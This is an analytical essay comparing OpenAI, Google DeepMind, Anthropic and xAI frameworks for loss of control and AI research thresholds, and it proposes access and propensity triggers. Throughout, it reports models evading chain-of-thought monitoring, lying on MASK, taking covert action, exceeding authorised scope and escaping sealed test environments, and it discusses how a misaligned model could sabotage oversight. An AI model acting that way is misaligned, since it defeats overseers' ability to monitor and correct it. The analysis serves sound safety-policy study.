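Google DeepMind separates stealth from the ability to do difficult work, which it covers with its levels for AI research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, combines the two. It sorts models into three tiers for loss of control:

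| Tier | Ability to work alone | Deception and evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but falls short of expert humans | Shows basic situational awareness when testers draw it out; deceives in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert human on complex, sustained tasks | Can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring |
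| 3 | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Has enough stealth that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control |

OpenAI describes these tiers, except those for risks related to AI self-improvement, as exploratory and likely to change. It attaches no particular safeguard to any of them and instead applies its general rule that it won't deploy a model whose residual risk is above acceptable levels.

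Tier 3 closely resembles the Level 2 that Google DeepMind dropped a month earlier. In both, the developer can monitor the model but cannot tell whether it is escaping control.

Combining autonomy with evasion makes sense, since each is much less dangerous without the other. But OpenAI doesn't explain how to classify a model that meets only half of a tier's description. In its highest tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, it puts a capitalised "OR" between two conditions to show that either is enough. The loss-of-control tiers have no "OR", so presumably a model has to meet both conditions. A model that works as well as an expert but deceives clumsily would then not reach Tier 2, but it wouldn't fit Tier 1 either, because models in Tier 1 are supposed to be worse than experts.

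GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, is a hard case for Tier 2. OpenAI has reported that Astra has lower monitorability and sometimes evaded monitoring in adversarial tests. Read literally, however, Tier 2 requires that a model be able to evade detection reliably and across a variety of methods. Occasional success under adversarial conditions may show only that the monitor has gaps.

A more cautious reading is also possible, because OpenAI treats what testers draw out of a model as a lower bound on what it can do, and has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. By that standard, some evasion in tests is a sign that better prompting or more attempts might produce reliable evasion. The framework doesn't specify how often a model must succeed to count as reliable, so whether Astra meets Tier 2 depends on what the framework calls a "holistic judgment".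 OpenAI has committed to documenting that judgment in a report on each model the framework covers.

Lower monitorability is a separate problem from evasion, and Tier 2 doesn't capture it well. Suppose a model's reasoning becomes terser, and a monitor that caught 95% of planted misbehaviour now catches 70%. The developer misses six times as much (30% rather than 5%), although the model hasn't evaded anything and its ability to do so may not have changed. This might not register under Tier 2, which describes what the model can do. It would have counted towards Google DeepMind's old Level 2 whatever the cause, because that level described what the developer could still detect.

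According to Zvi, Argon can often defeat chain-of-thought monitoring when motivated to, but doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. Such a model might match an expert when it reasons openly and evade the monitor when it reasons covertly, but be unable to do both at once. It would appear to meet both halves of Tier 2. But serious sabotage is presumably a hard task, and the one where the model would most need to hide its reasoning. A better test would require the model to do difficult work and evade the monitor in the same run.

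### How exact could the definition be?

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary published by the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2026, calls the definition of Google DeepMind's level "notably vague" and objects that it isn't clear which evaluations would show that a model has reached it. The author, a member of the Centre's staff writing in a personal capacity, welcomes most of the new version and considers this arguably the most important tracked level to get right.

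The wording is vague enough that two honest assessors could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model has "enough" stealth, what counts as "basic" oversight, and when the undermining of control becomes "significant". A company under pressure to release a model could interpret each term in its own favour without contradicting the text.

Google DeepMind has some good reasons not to write tests into the framework, though. One is that tests go out of date. By the time it assessed Gemini 3 Pro, it had retired several older cybersecurity tests as uninformative and commissioned a harder set because it expected the main one to become too easy. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the main set, but none of the 13 new ones from start to finish. If the framework had fixed the threshold at, say, 10 of those 12, the company would have had to treat the model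 as past it because of a test that had become too easy. Tests published in full can also end up in the training data of later models, which might then recognise them.

A fixed score would also be arbitrary, because nobody knows how success on tests like these translates into success against a real company's defences. OpenAI clarifies its tiers with examples, such as inserting flaws that survive expert review, but the examples still rely on vague words like "reliably" and "subtle".

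These difficulties are a better reason for omitting a list of tests than for omitting definitions. Google DeepMind could say what oversight it regards as basic, for instance whether it includes an automated monitor or only staff reviewing a sample of the model's work. This would make the level much clearer, since stealth can only be judged against the oversight a model has to evade, and it wouldn't tie the company to any particular test. The company could also choose the tests and the passing score before it assesses each model, lodge them with an outside body if publishing them would spoil them, and report the results against that score. The tests could then change from one model to the next, but the company couldn't decide what a result means after seeing it.

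The control evaluation in version 2.0 was already a rule of this kind. It counted Level 2 as reached if the monitoring failed a test designed to break it. It set no score and named no particular test, and testers could have made the exercise harder as models improved. Version 3.1 still provides for red-teaming the safeguards, so the company may well have the evidence that such a rule would need, but it no longer commits in advance to what a failure would mean.

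## Levels for autonomy, AI research and trusted access

An AI company whose model can do research will use it to help build the next model, including writing training code, running experiments and helping to test the new model. This work requires wide permissions, and the more the model produces, the smaller the share of its output people have time to check. If it were misaligned, it would have a better opportunity for sabotage than almost any model outside the company. Developers therefore use skill at AI research as a stand-in for misalignment risk, because they can be fairly sure that such a model will have the opportunity to do harm, even though they may not know whether it is inclined to.

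Flynn and colleagues gave much the same reason for applying Google DeepMind's research levels to misalignment.

The speed of research matters too. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that if each model helps produce the next one sooner, people have less time to check that it is safe before it starts work on its own successor. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better AI systems with little or no human involvement.) Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that AI systems might by then be doing much of the research behind the company's risk assessments, so people would have to consider whether the models had manipulated the evidence.

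But a developer can't infer a model's intent from research speed. Models A and B, which were equally capable but differed a hundredfold in risk, would cross a research threshold at the same time.

It isn't a very good guide to opportunity either. Suppose that researchers at one company use AI for most of their coding but read everything it writes, and the company's progress doubles. A second company lets a model approve changes to its monitoring software without review, but it is short of chips, so its progress barely speeds up. Only the first would cross a threshold based on speed, although the second has given its model a much better chance to do harm. The first case isn't far-fetched. METR found that human researchers at Anthropic remained in control while progress roughly doubled, with much of the acceleration coming from their use of models as research assistants, according to The Indian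 Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### Anthropic's older threshold

In March 2025, Anthropic divided its threshold for AI research into two levels. The lower one, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. The higher one was the ability to dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth in computing power and in how efficiently algorithms use it.

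Once a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how it had mitigated them (Anthropic, 2026). Capability thresholds have a weakness, which is that developers can't tell from a high score what to investigate next. This requirement addressed it by obliging Anthropic to investigate misalignment and argue that the danger was under control, even if nobody had seen the model misbehave.

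It was hard to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". No standard test shows whether a model can do a junior AI researcher's job, and a model may write better code than any new recruit but be worse at noticing that an experiment makes no sense.

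Anthropic had already found a way around this problem when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, by committing to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It is much easier to tell whether a new model is better than an old one than whether it can replace a person. A relative trigger like this works well for a report, which takes some staff time. It would work less well for expensive safeguards, because it would apply to each clearly better model even if the improvement didn't make it more dangerous.

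### Anthropic's current thresholds

Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 determination, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The old version set capability levels and the safeguards required at each to keep risk acceptable, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

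One of the new thresholds concerns misalignment directly. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), it had the title "High-stakes sabotage opportunities". By July 2026 the title was "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", though the condition itself had not changed. It applies to AI systems that:

- people rely on heavily;
- have extensive access to sensitive assets; and
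- have "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge".

Together, these must make it plausible that the systems could, deliberately or inadvertently, carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to apply first to systems used widely inside major AI companies, where they could manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about their safety.

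The new title is a little misleading, since a system can cross the threshold without being misaligned. The condition is about what the system could do "if directed toward this goal", so a well-behaved model with enough trust, access and ability would cross the threshold.

The other threshold, automated research, would eventually cover fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic applies it only to AI research. The threshold is met if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic defines this acceleration as an observed or expected doubling of the rate of progress, where automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

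Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A doubled rate would therefore bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year, rather than an 18-fold one.

Researchers who become twice as productive will probably not double the pace of progress, because experiments still need chips and time. According to The Indian Express, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, while the company's capability scores were rising only about 1.9 times as fast as before. Staff may well overestimate their gains, but much of what limits progress also lies outside their individual work.

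Between April and July 2026, Anthropic made the acceleration test stricter. Version 3.1 compared progress with the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 also compares it with the fastest progress that the company has observed, without such help, over at least three generations of models. The trend must also now seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas before it was enough that it "could".

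Suppose that, without AI help, a capability index is expected to rise 10 points a year and its fastest sustained rise was 14 points a year. It now rises 22 points a year. Under version 3.1, this would count as a doubling, since 22 is more than twice 10. Under version 3.4, the index would have to rise 28 points a year, twice 14. The change is sensible because progress sometimes speeds up through a research breakthrough or rapid hiring, and a company shouldn't mistake this for automation. But a model that met the threshold under version 3.1 could fail to meet it under version 3.4 without being any less capable.

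The two thresholds lead to quite different duties:

| | Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | Automated research |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic plans to do | Describe its systems' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall risk in regular Risk Reports | Pursue ambitious security research; log and analyse all critical AI development; assess alignment systematically; improve its own red-teaming; publish reports with external review |
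| What it recommends for the industry | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage | A strong argument that neither users, insiders nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |
| What it says about meeting the recommendation | Expects to meet it continually, without a guarantee | Expects to lead the industry, without a guarantee about safety |

The recommendations keep the affirmative case in the form of a "strong argument". Anthropic allows this argument to be simple at first and to rely mainly on what the models can't do. As the danger becomes harder to rule out, the argument will probably need some combination of restricted access, code review, monitoring, and evidence that the models lack the ability or propensity to commit sabotage.

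Anthropic now has a misalignment threshold that applies earlier than AI R&D-4 did, since moderate ability is enough to cross it, but crossing it requires less of the company. A developer can more easily admit to crossing a threshold if it only has to write a report. The weaker requirement may be worthwhile if it leads to candid reports, but not if reports replace safeguards.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

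In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI divided dangerous abilities into tracked categories, which had thresholds and safeguards, and research categories, which it was still studying. The tracked categories were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The research categories were long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

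Apart from the last, these research categories are the abilities that matter most if a model is misaligned. To become a tracked category, an ability had to meet five criteria: it has a plausible path to severe harm, OpenAI can measure it, and the harm would be severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI said it was still developing threat models and evaluations for the research categories, so the first two criteria seem to be the main obstacles. Sandbagging, for example, is hard to test for because it consists of deliberately doing badly on tests. It also doesn't lead to severe harm by itself, since a model that hides its hacking ability does no damage until it hacks something. Undermining safeguards likewise causes harm by letting a model use some other dangerous ability. Because both abilities make other dangers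 worse, a list that requires a separate path to harm for each ability will tend to leave them out.

The requirement to measure is defensible, since a threshold that nobody can test for is of little use. But its drawback is that the harder a danger is to measure, the less OpenAI has to do about it. OpenAI could have avoided this by adding duties that don't depend on measurement, such as requiring human approval before a model may change the software that monitors it.

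Under OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement, a model reaches High if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time needed to develop a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

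AI Lab Watch, a project that scores AI companies on safety, has criticised OpenAI's choice of which categories trigger safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's 2025 framework required these safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity, but required only tighter security for a model rated High in self-improvement. Hacking skills would help a misaligned model escape, but a model that works as a research engineer on its own successor is at least as well placed to commit sabotage. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't resolve this problem, because it adds tiers for loss of control without attaching particular safeguards to them.

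Google DeepMind has two levels for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level when people have used it to speed up AI development substantially beyond historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Since September 2025, the company's safety case reviews have also covered large-scale internal deployments of models at these levels. This fits the reasoning behind the stand-in better than a rule about releases does, because a research model could cause harm long before any customer used it.

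All three companies therefore ask whether models can replace researchers and whether they speed up progress, but they put the lines in different places:

| | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | All its research scientists and engineers | Twice as fast | Progress without significant AI help, expected and observed |
| OpenAI, April 2025 (Critical) | A superhuman research scientist | Five times as fast for several months | 2024 |
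| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Any team working on AI at Google | Substantially faster | Historical rates |

A model that tripled the speed of research could cross Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's Critical one. OpenAI's baseline has the advantage of being fixed, whereas Anthropic must estimate how fast its research would be progressing without AI, which gets harder as fewer researchers work without AI.

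### November 2026

The first real test of such a threshold came at Anthropic, shortly before it sold shares to the public. In the prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026, the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how the company then amended the passage. On November 2, it added that it had missed such an acceleration in the past and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for doubling the pace of progress. On November 10, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

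A day earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2. In the system card, the company wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff.

As Zinner notes, both statements can be true. The policy lets Anthropic count an expected doubling as well as an observed one. The acceleration test also concerns the whole company's progress, which doesn't depend on any one released model. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic had three newer models in internal use, the last of which finished training in September or October. Zvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress hadn't sped up, apart from a single jump with Mythos. Including the internal models makes that much harder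 to argue.

Acting on expectations makes sense here because by the time a benchmark shows that progress has sped up, the research responsible is already over, and the models it produced are probably being used to develop the next generation. But it also means outsiders can't check the decision. Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner points out that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from describing some of the evidence, including forecasts for future models.

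METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The results it could publish were close to the threshold. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account, METR estimated the overall acceleration at about twofold, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI.

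METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, which put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated that figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of July 15 had plausibly already crossed the threshold, but that the catastrophic risk from them was low, as Anthropic had also concluded. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. But Ajeya Cotra of METR, responding to the October findings, wrote in a comment quoted by Zvi that it looked as if the threshold "has already been crossed".

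Progress at twice the old rate is hardly more dangerous than progress at 1.97 times that rate. Any threshold on a continuous quantity is somewhat arbitrary, but here the gap between the two figures is also smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so a company that waited until it was confident of a doubling would act late, while one that acted as soon as it couldn't rule out a doubling would already have acted. METR's two conclusions also fit the criticism that research speed is an imperfect stand-in for risk, because if the July models had crossed the threshold and still posed little risk, something other than research speed was keeping the risk down.

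### What the determination changed

In the November 10 filing, Anthropic wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would publish further reports. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised on November 5 to publish the company's own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy and its new safety measures.

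On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future ones. He also said the company had delayed its next pretraining run, the first and longest stage of building a model, until January, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

Of the two measures, at least the delay can't have been a response to the determination, because Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in the October 26 filing, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. Anthropic may, however, have seen the determination coming. In the announcement, which Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Amodei presents the waiting period as an experiment and a "first small step towards a speed limit",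 without mentioning the threshold.

The policy does not make clear how much the determination obliges Anthropic to do. The plans in the table above should apply, though several describe work that was already under way. Anthropic must also obtain a full external review if it publishes a heavily redacted Risk Report on a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses the automated research threshold. But Anthropic declared the threshold met because of models that it expected to have later. On a literal reading, no existing model had crossed it, so the review requirement might not apply to any of them yet. Anthropic's commitment to delay development if necessary when it is clearly in the lead also covers models that it "will imminently develop". Anthropic should use the same wording for the external review requirement.

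Häggström considers the 14-day delay absurdly short. In his scenario, six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, and the waits add up to 84 days. The Straits Times reports that the delay could grow over time. Tech Trenches complains that outsiders can't check whether Anthropic follows the rule, and that the company itself decides which research counts as improving capabilities.

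The waiting period does match the danger in one respect, because limiting speed is the natural response if models improve faster than people can check them. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes a more ambitious version, in which a company works out how fast it could safely advance and commits to going no faster, unless this would put it behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Anthropic's 14 days don't seem to come from such a calculation.

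The rule leaves a gap for misalignment, because Anthropic may still use the new model for research on safety, alignment and security during the 14 days. A misaligned model could do some of its worst damage there, by weakening the security that contains it or the tests meant to catch it. The exception is reasonable if the worry is speed, since safety research needs to keep up, but a waiting period designed for misalignment would restrict this work first, or at least have people or older models check it.

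### Access as a trigger

The 14-day rule restricts what a model may work on, regardless of the model's properties. Anthropic's misalignment threshold, listed in a column headed "Capability or usage threshold", also depends partly on how a model is used. A model can therefore cross this threshold without any new training, for example if someone gives it permission to change training data without review.

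An access trigger is a condition on such permissions. For instance, a developer could require an argument about misalignment before any model may edit the code that monitors it, approve changes to a successor's training, or decide which safety results people see. An important advantage over testing is that a model can't hide its permissions from the developer that granted them, whereas it might hide an ability by failing a test on purpose. The developer also knows about the permissions beforehand, so it doesn't have to forecast progress or wait for a benchmark.

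A capability threshold can single out the wrong model when a less capable one has much broader permissions. Suppose a highly capable model has almost no permissions and a modestly capable model has very broad ones, but the two are equally likely to be misaligned and face equally good safeguards. If the highly capable model has a 90% chance of being able to carry out some act of sabotage and a 1% chance of an opportunity, multiplying the two gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. If the modestly capable model has a 20% chance of being able to and a 90% chance of an opportunity, the result is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, which is twenty times as high.

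Anthropic's threshold may also fail to cover the modest model. Suppose a company uses an old, cheap model to approve thousands of changes a day to the code that trains its newest model, and nobody reviews the approvals. The company relies heavily on the old model and gives it extensive access, but the model may be too simple for "subterfuge". Its errors could still let through a flaw that a more capable model had planted. The threshold covers inadvertent sabotage, but only by systems that have the required ability. It doesn't cover lesser harms, such as wiping a customer's database, because they don't raise the odds of a global catastrophe.

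Applying the trigger to anything with broad permissions, regardless of ability, would catch far too much, since companies already let simple scripts control important systems, and scripts don't scheme. It would also discourage the arrangement Redwood Research recommends, in which a model too weak to be plausibly deceptive monitors a stronger one. The old model in the example is similar to such a monitor, and replacing it with a more capable model might increase the risk.

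A better solution is to use a model's access to determine whether the developer must act, and then set the specific requirements according to the model's abilities. For a weak model with broad permissions, the developer would have to test how often it makes mistakes, check a sample of its decisions and make sure people can reverse them. For a model capable of deception, the developer would also have to argue that the model won't abuse its position or would be caught if it tried.

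Reliance is harder to measure than access. A company can list a model's permissions, but people come to rely on a model gradually. An engineer who reads every change in January may only skim them by June, even though the official process still requires human review. A developer could measure this by planting known errors in the model's work and recording how many the reviewers catch. If they caught 90% in January and 40% in June, review would have become much weaker even though the model's permissions hadn't changed.

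Permissions can also add up across agents. Anthropic designed Claude Fable 5.2 to coordinate more than 1,000 AI agents at a time, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. If each agent could change only one small part of a system, none would have extensive access, but together they might be able to change all of it. The developer should therefore apply an access trigger to the combined access of all copies of a model.

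Finally, a model may gain access that nobody meant to give it. Hindustan Times also reports that models from Anthropic and other developers got onto the internet from test environments that should have been sealed off, then breached outside organisations. A list of granted permissions would not have shown that access. To know what a model can reach, the developer has to test the barriers around it, and how well they hold depends partly on the model's hacking ability.

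## Thresholds on measured propensity

An access trigger applies to both model A and model B if they have the same permissions, even though one of these equally capable models is a hundred times as likely as the other to be seriously misaligned. The obvious remedy is a propensity threshold, which triggers safeguards based on measurements of how each model tends to behave.

### What the threshold has to specify

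A developer couldn't apply a rule like "the model must deceive users less than 1% of the time" without settling several details first. Someone has to decide which statements count as deception, who grades them, and whether the 1% is a share of answers, conversations or whole tasks. The rate will also depend on what the model is doing, which tools and instructions it has, and how much pressure it is under to deceive. Finally, the rule has to specify how confident the developer must be that the rate is below 1%.

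A fuller version might give the model its planned permissions only if the developer can show, with 95% confidence, that the model tries to weaken its monitoring in fewer than 1 in 10,000 coding tasks. The developer would draw the tasks at random from the company's own work and test the model with those same permissions and no instruction to misbehave.

The choice of situations matters most. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of tasks in which its goal conflicts with a rule, and in 1 in 100,000 of all other tasks. If such conflicts come up in 1 in 10,000 real tasks, its overall rate is:

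0.0001 × 0.2 + 0.9999 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000

Testers will measure a propensity of 20% if they build every test around a conflict, but 0.003% if they sample ordinary tasks. Both figures are correct, so whether the model passes a 1% ceiling depends on the choice of tests. If the company later gives the model work in which 1 task in 100 involves a conflict, the real rate rises to about 0.2%, almost seventy times the rate measured on ordinary tasks, even though the model hasn't changed.

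Measured propensity can depend heavily on the test setup. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) compares how often three of the company's models cooperated with misuse. In chat, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 14% of cases, less often than Grok 4 (19%) and Grok 4.1 (33%). xAI also tested the models as agents, with a system prompt (standing instructions given to a model before any user message) that encouraged misuse. In this test Grok 4.20 cooperated most often, at 32%, compared with 16% and 20% for the other two. xAI says this is because Grok 4.20 had become better at following system prompts.

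A behaviour's label can also be misleading. xAI reports that Grok 4.20 engaged in "sabotage" against xAI in 4% of the relevant tests, down from 12% for both earlier models. These tests check whether a model acts unprompted against an operator with highly unethical aims, such as one deliberately flooding a village, and some people would want a model to do this more often. A ceiling on "sabotage" therefore means little unless the developer says what the model would be sabotaging.

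### xAI's ceiling on dishonesty

xAI is unusual in having set a number for a propensity at all. In its *Risk Management Framework*, dated August 20, xAI (2025) made it a condition of deployment that a model's dishonesty rate stay below "1 out of 2" on a benchmark called MASK. The ceiling came under the heading of loss of control, and the company planned to add others. In December, xAI (2025) kept it unchanged in a new framework.

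MASK consists of 1,000 questions. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), testers put the model in a scenario where lying would be advantageous and record its answer. They then find out what it believes in a separate scenario and compare that belief with the answer. The model counts as lying if it has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it, so an honest mistake doesn't count.

Answers to questions on which the model has no consistent belief don't count as lies either, so the score depends partly on ability. Suppose a weak model has consistent beliefs on 60% of the questions and lies on 70% of those. It scores 42% and passes. A stronger model has consistent beliefs on 90% and lies on 60% of those. It scores 54% and fails, though it lies less often when it has a consistent belief.

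| Model | Version of the test | Dishonesty rate | Ceiling in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (August 2025) | MASK | 43% | 50% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 (August 2025) | MASK | 71.9% | 50% |
| Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | MASK | 49% when it reasons first, 46% when it answers directly | 50% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent (April 2026) | Modified MASK | 27% | 50% |
| Grok 4.20, multiple agents (April 2026) | None | Not reported | 50% |
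| Grok 4.5 (mid-2026) | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% | None |
| Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% | None |

Grok 4's score depends on its system prompt as well as its training. xAI found that a system prompt telling the model to be honest sharply reduced deception, and adopted this as its main safeguard. A ceiling on the score therefore applies to a specific combination of model and system prompt.

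xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a score of 49%, which is too close to the threshold to tell whether the true rate is below it. If we treat the 1,000 questions as a random sample of situations in which a model might lie, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way, so the true rate could easily be 51%. xAI's rule didn't account for uncertainty, so 49% was a pass.

According to xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, the model was well over the ceiling, but xAI released it anyway. The company explained that it intended the model for coding and didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the result did not "currently pose serious concerns". It also judged the overall risk low because the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4.

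A post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objects that the ceiling had no exception for a model's capabilities or intended use. It also questions how an account of loss of control could leave out coding agents. This objection seems right, because a coding agent can act on computer systems directly. The appeal to weak capabilities is a better argument, and Google DeepMind also used it when outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro sometimes deceived strategically. But xAI could have written this exception into the rule beforehand, for instance by applying the ceiling only to models above a certain level of capability. When a company invents an exception after a failed test, outsiders learn very little about when it will make another.

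Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or as several agents working together. xAI reported no MASK score for the multi-agent version because the test requires system prompts that interfere with each agent's instructions. xAI therefore released that version without being able to apply its only numerical criterion for loss of control.

xAI (2026) replaced the framework on June 30, 2026. The new version still names deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as propensities to measure, but it sets no ceiling on MASK scores and no other numerical threshold. The decision now rests on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Accordingly, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* calls the model's dishonesty score "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

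xAI had also changed the test. MASK-Rectified no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The correction is sensible, but it means the new scores can't be compared with the old ones, and the old ceiling of 50% would not constrain models that score below 2%. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* shows the rate of lying nearly tripling from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6. A ceiling of 1% would have caught this increase, though it is unclear whether that would have mattered for loss of control.

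The original ceiling was lax, the framework gave no reason for choosing one half, and crossing it had no consequence. But because the ceiling was specific, anyone who read the model card could see that xAI had broken its own rule. Outsiders can't make the same check of Gemini 4 Argon against Google DeepMind's vaguer stealth level. xAI could have fixed the number and the test, but instead it removed what let outsiders check its compliance.

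### Propensities without a fixed number

The EU's Code of Practice lists a model's propensities, alongside its capabilities, as sources of severe risk that companies have to consider. These propensities include misalignment with human intent, a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, resistance to having its goals changed, power-seeking, and collusion with other AI systems, as well as bias and unreliable performance.

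The Code requires measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, so a company can use propensities to refine a tier but can't define one by propensity alone. The Code also leaves open whether propensity results should raise or lower a model's tier. One company might place a capable model in a higher tier because it schemes in tests, while another might place an equally capable model in a lower tier because it doesn't. Lowering the tier is much riskier, because it relies on the absence of bad behaviour in tests that the model may have recognised.

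OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that evidence about propensities can stop a release without a published numerical threshold. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision was commercially costly because OpenAI has close competitors, and a capability threshold would not have triggered it.

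But OpenAI's published tiers for loss of control do not include a limit on how often a model may exceed its authority before the company must hold it back. Outsiders cannot tell how bad the results were, or whether OpenAI would hold a model back again if the results were similar and the launch more urgent. Holding back a public release also does not by itself restrict use inside the company, where a model that exceeds its authority may have wider permissions.

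### Tests under pressure

Any threshold on propensity needs a way to measure it, and the most direct is to give the model a chance to act harmfully and see whether it does. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives models simulated tools, including some that would enable dangerous actions, and records which they use. This measures what a model would do with an ability, even one it lacks now. Its designers expected that models with safety training would rarely choose a harmful option in a neutral setting, so they added pressure in the form of scarce resources, time limits and urgent missions. They also check automatically that each scenario has a solution, so that an impossible task doesn't push a model toward a harmful tool.

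A propensity threshold must specify the amount of pressure on the model. Suppose model C misbehaves in 1% of cases under light pressure, 2% under moderate pressure and 5% under heavy pressure, while model D's rates are 0%, 0% and 40%. D's average across the three levels is much higher, at about 13% against C's 3%. But if heavy pressure almost never occurs in use, D will misbehave less often than C. Developers should therefore report the rate at each level of pressure and set ceilings for the levels they expect, with some margin in case they are wrong about which levels will occur.

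Apollo Research and OpenAI jointly tested whether training can lower such rates. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about written rules against covert action, such as secretly breaking a restriction or withholding important information. They then tested both models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training material, and o3's rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%.

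This large drop held up in situations that the training had not covered. The testers designed those situations to invite concealment, so the 0.4% doesn't predict the rate in ordinary use. The models' written reasoning often showed that they knew they were being tested, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models getting better at recognising tests.

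### Simulating ordinary use

Tests that tempt a model to misbehave can show what kinds of misbehaviour it will engage in, but not how often users will encounter them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a method that OpenAI developed to estimate this frequency. They take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then count instances of misbehaviour. Once the new model is in use, the same graders check its real conversations, so the researchers can compare the forecast with what happened.

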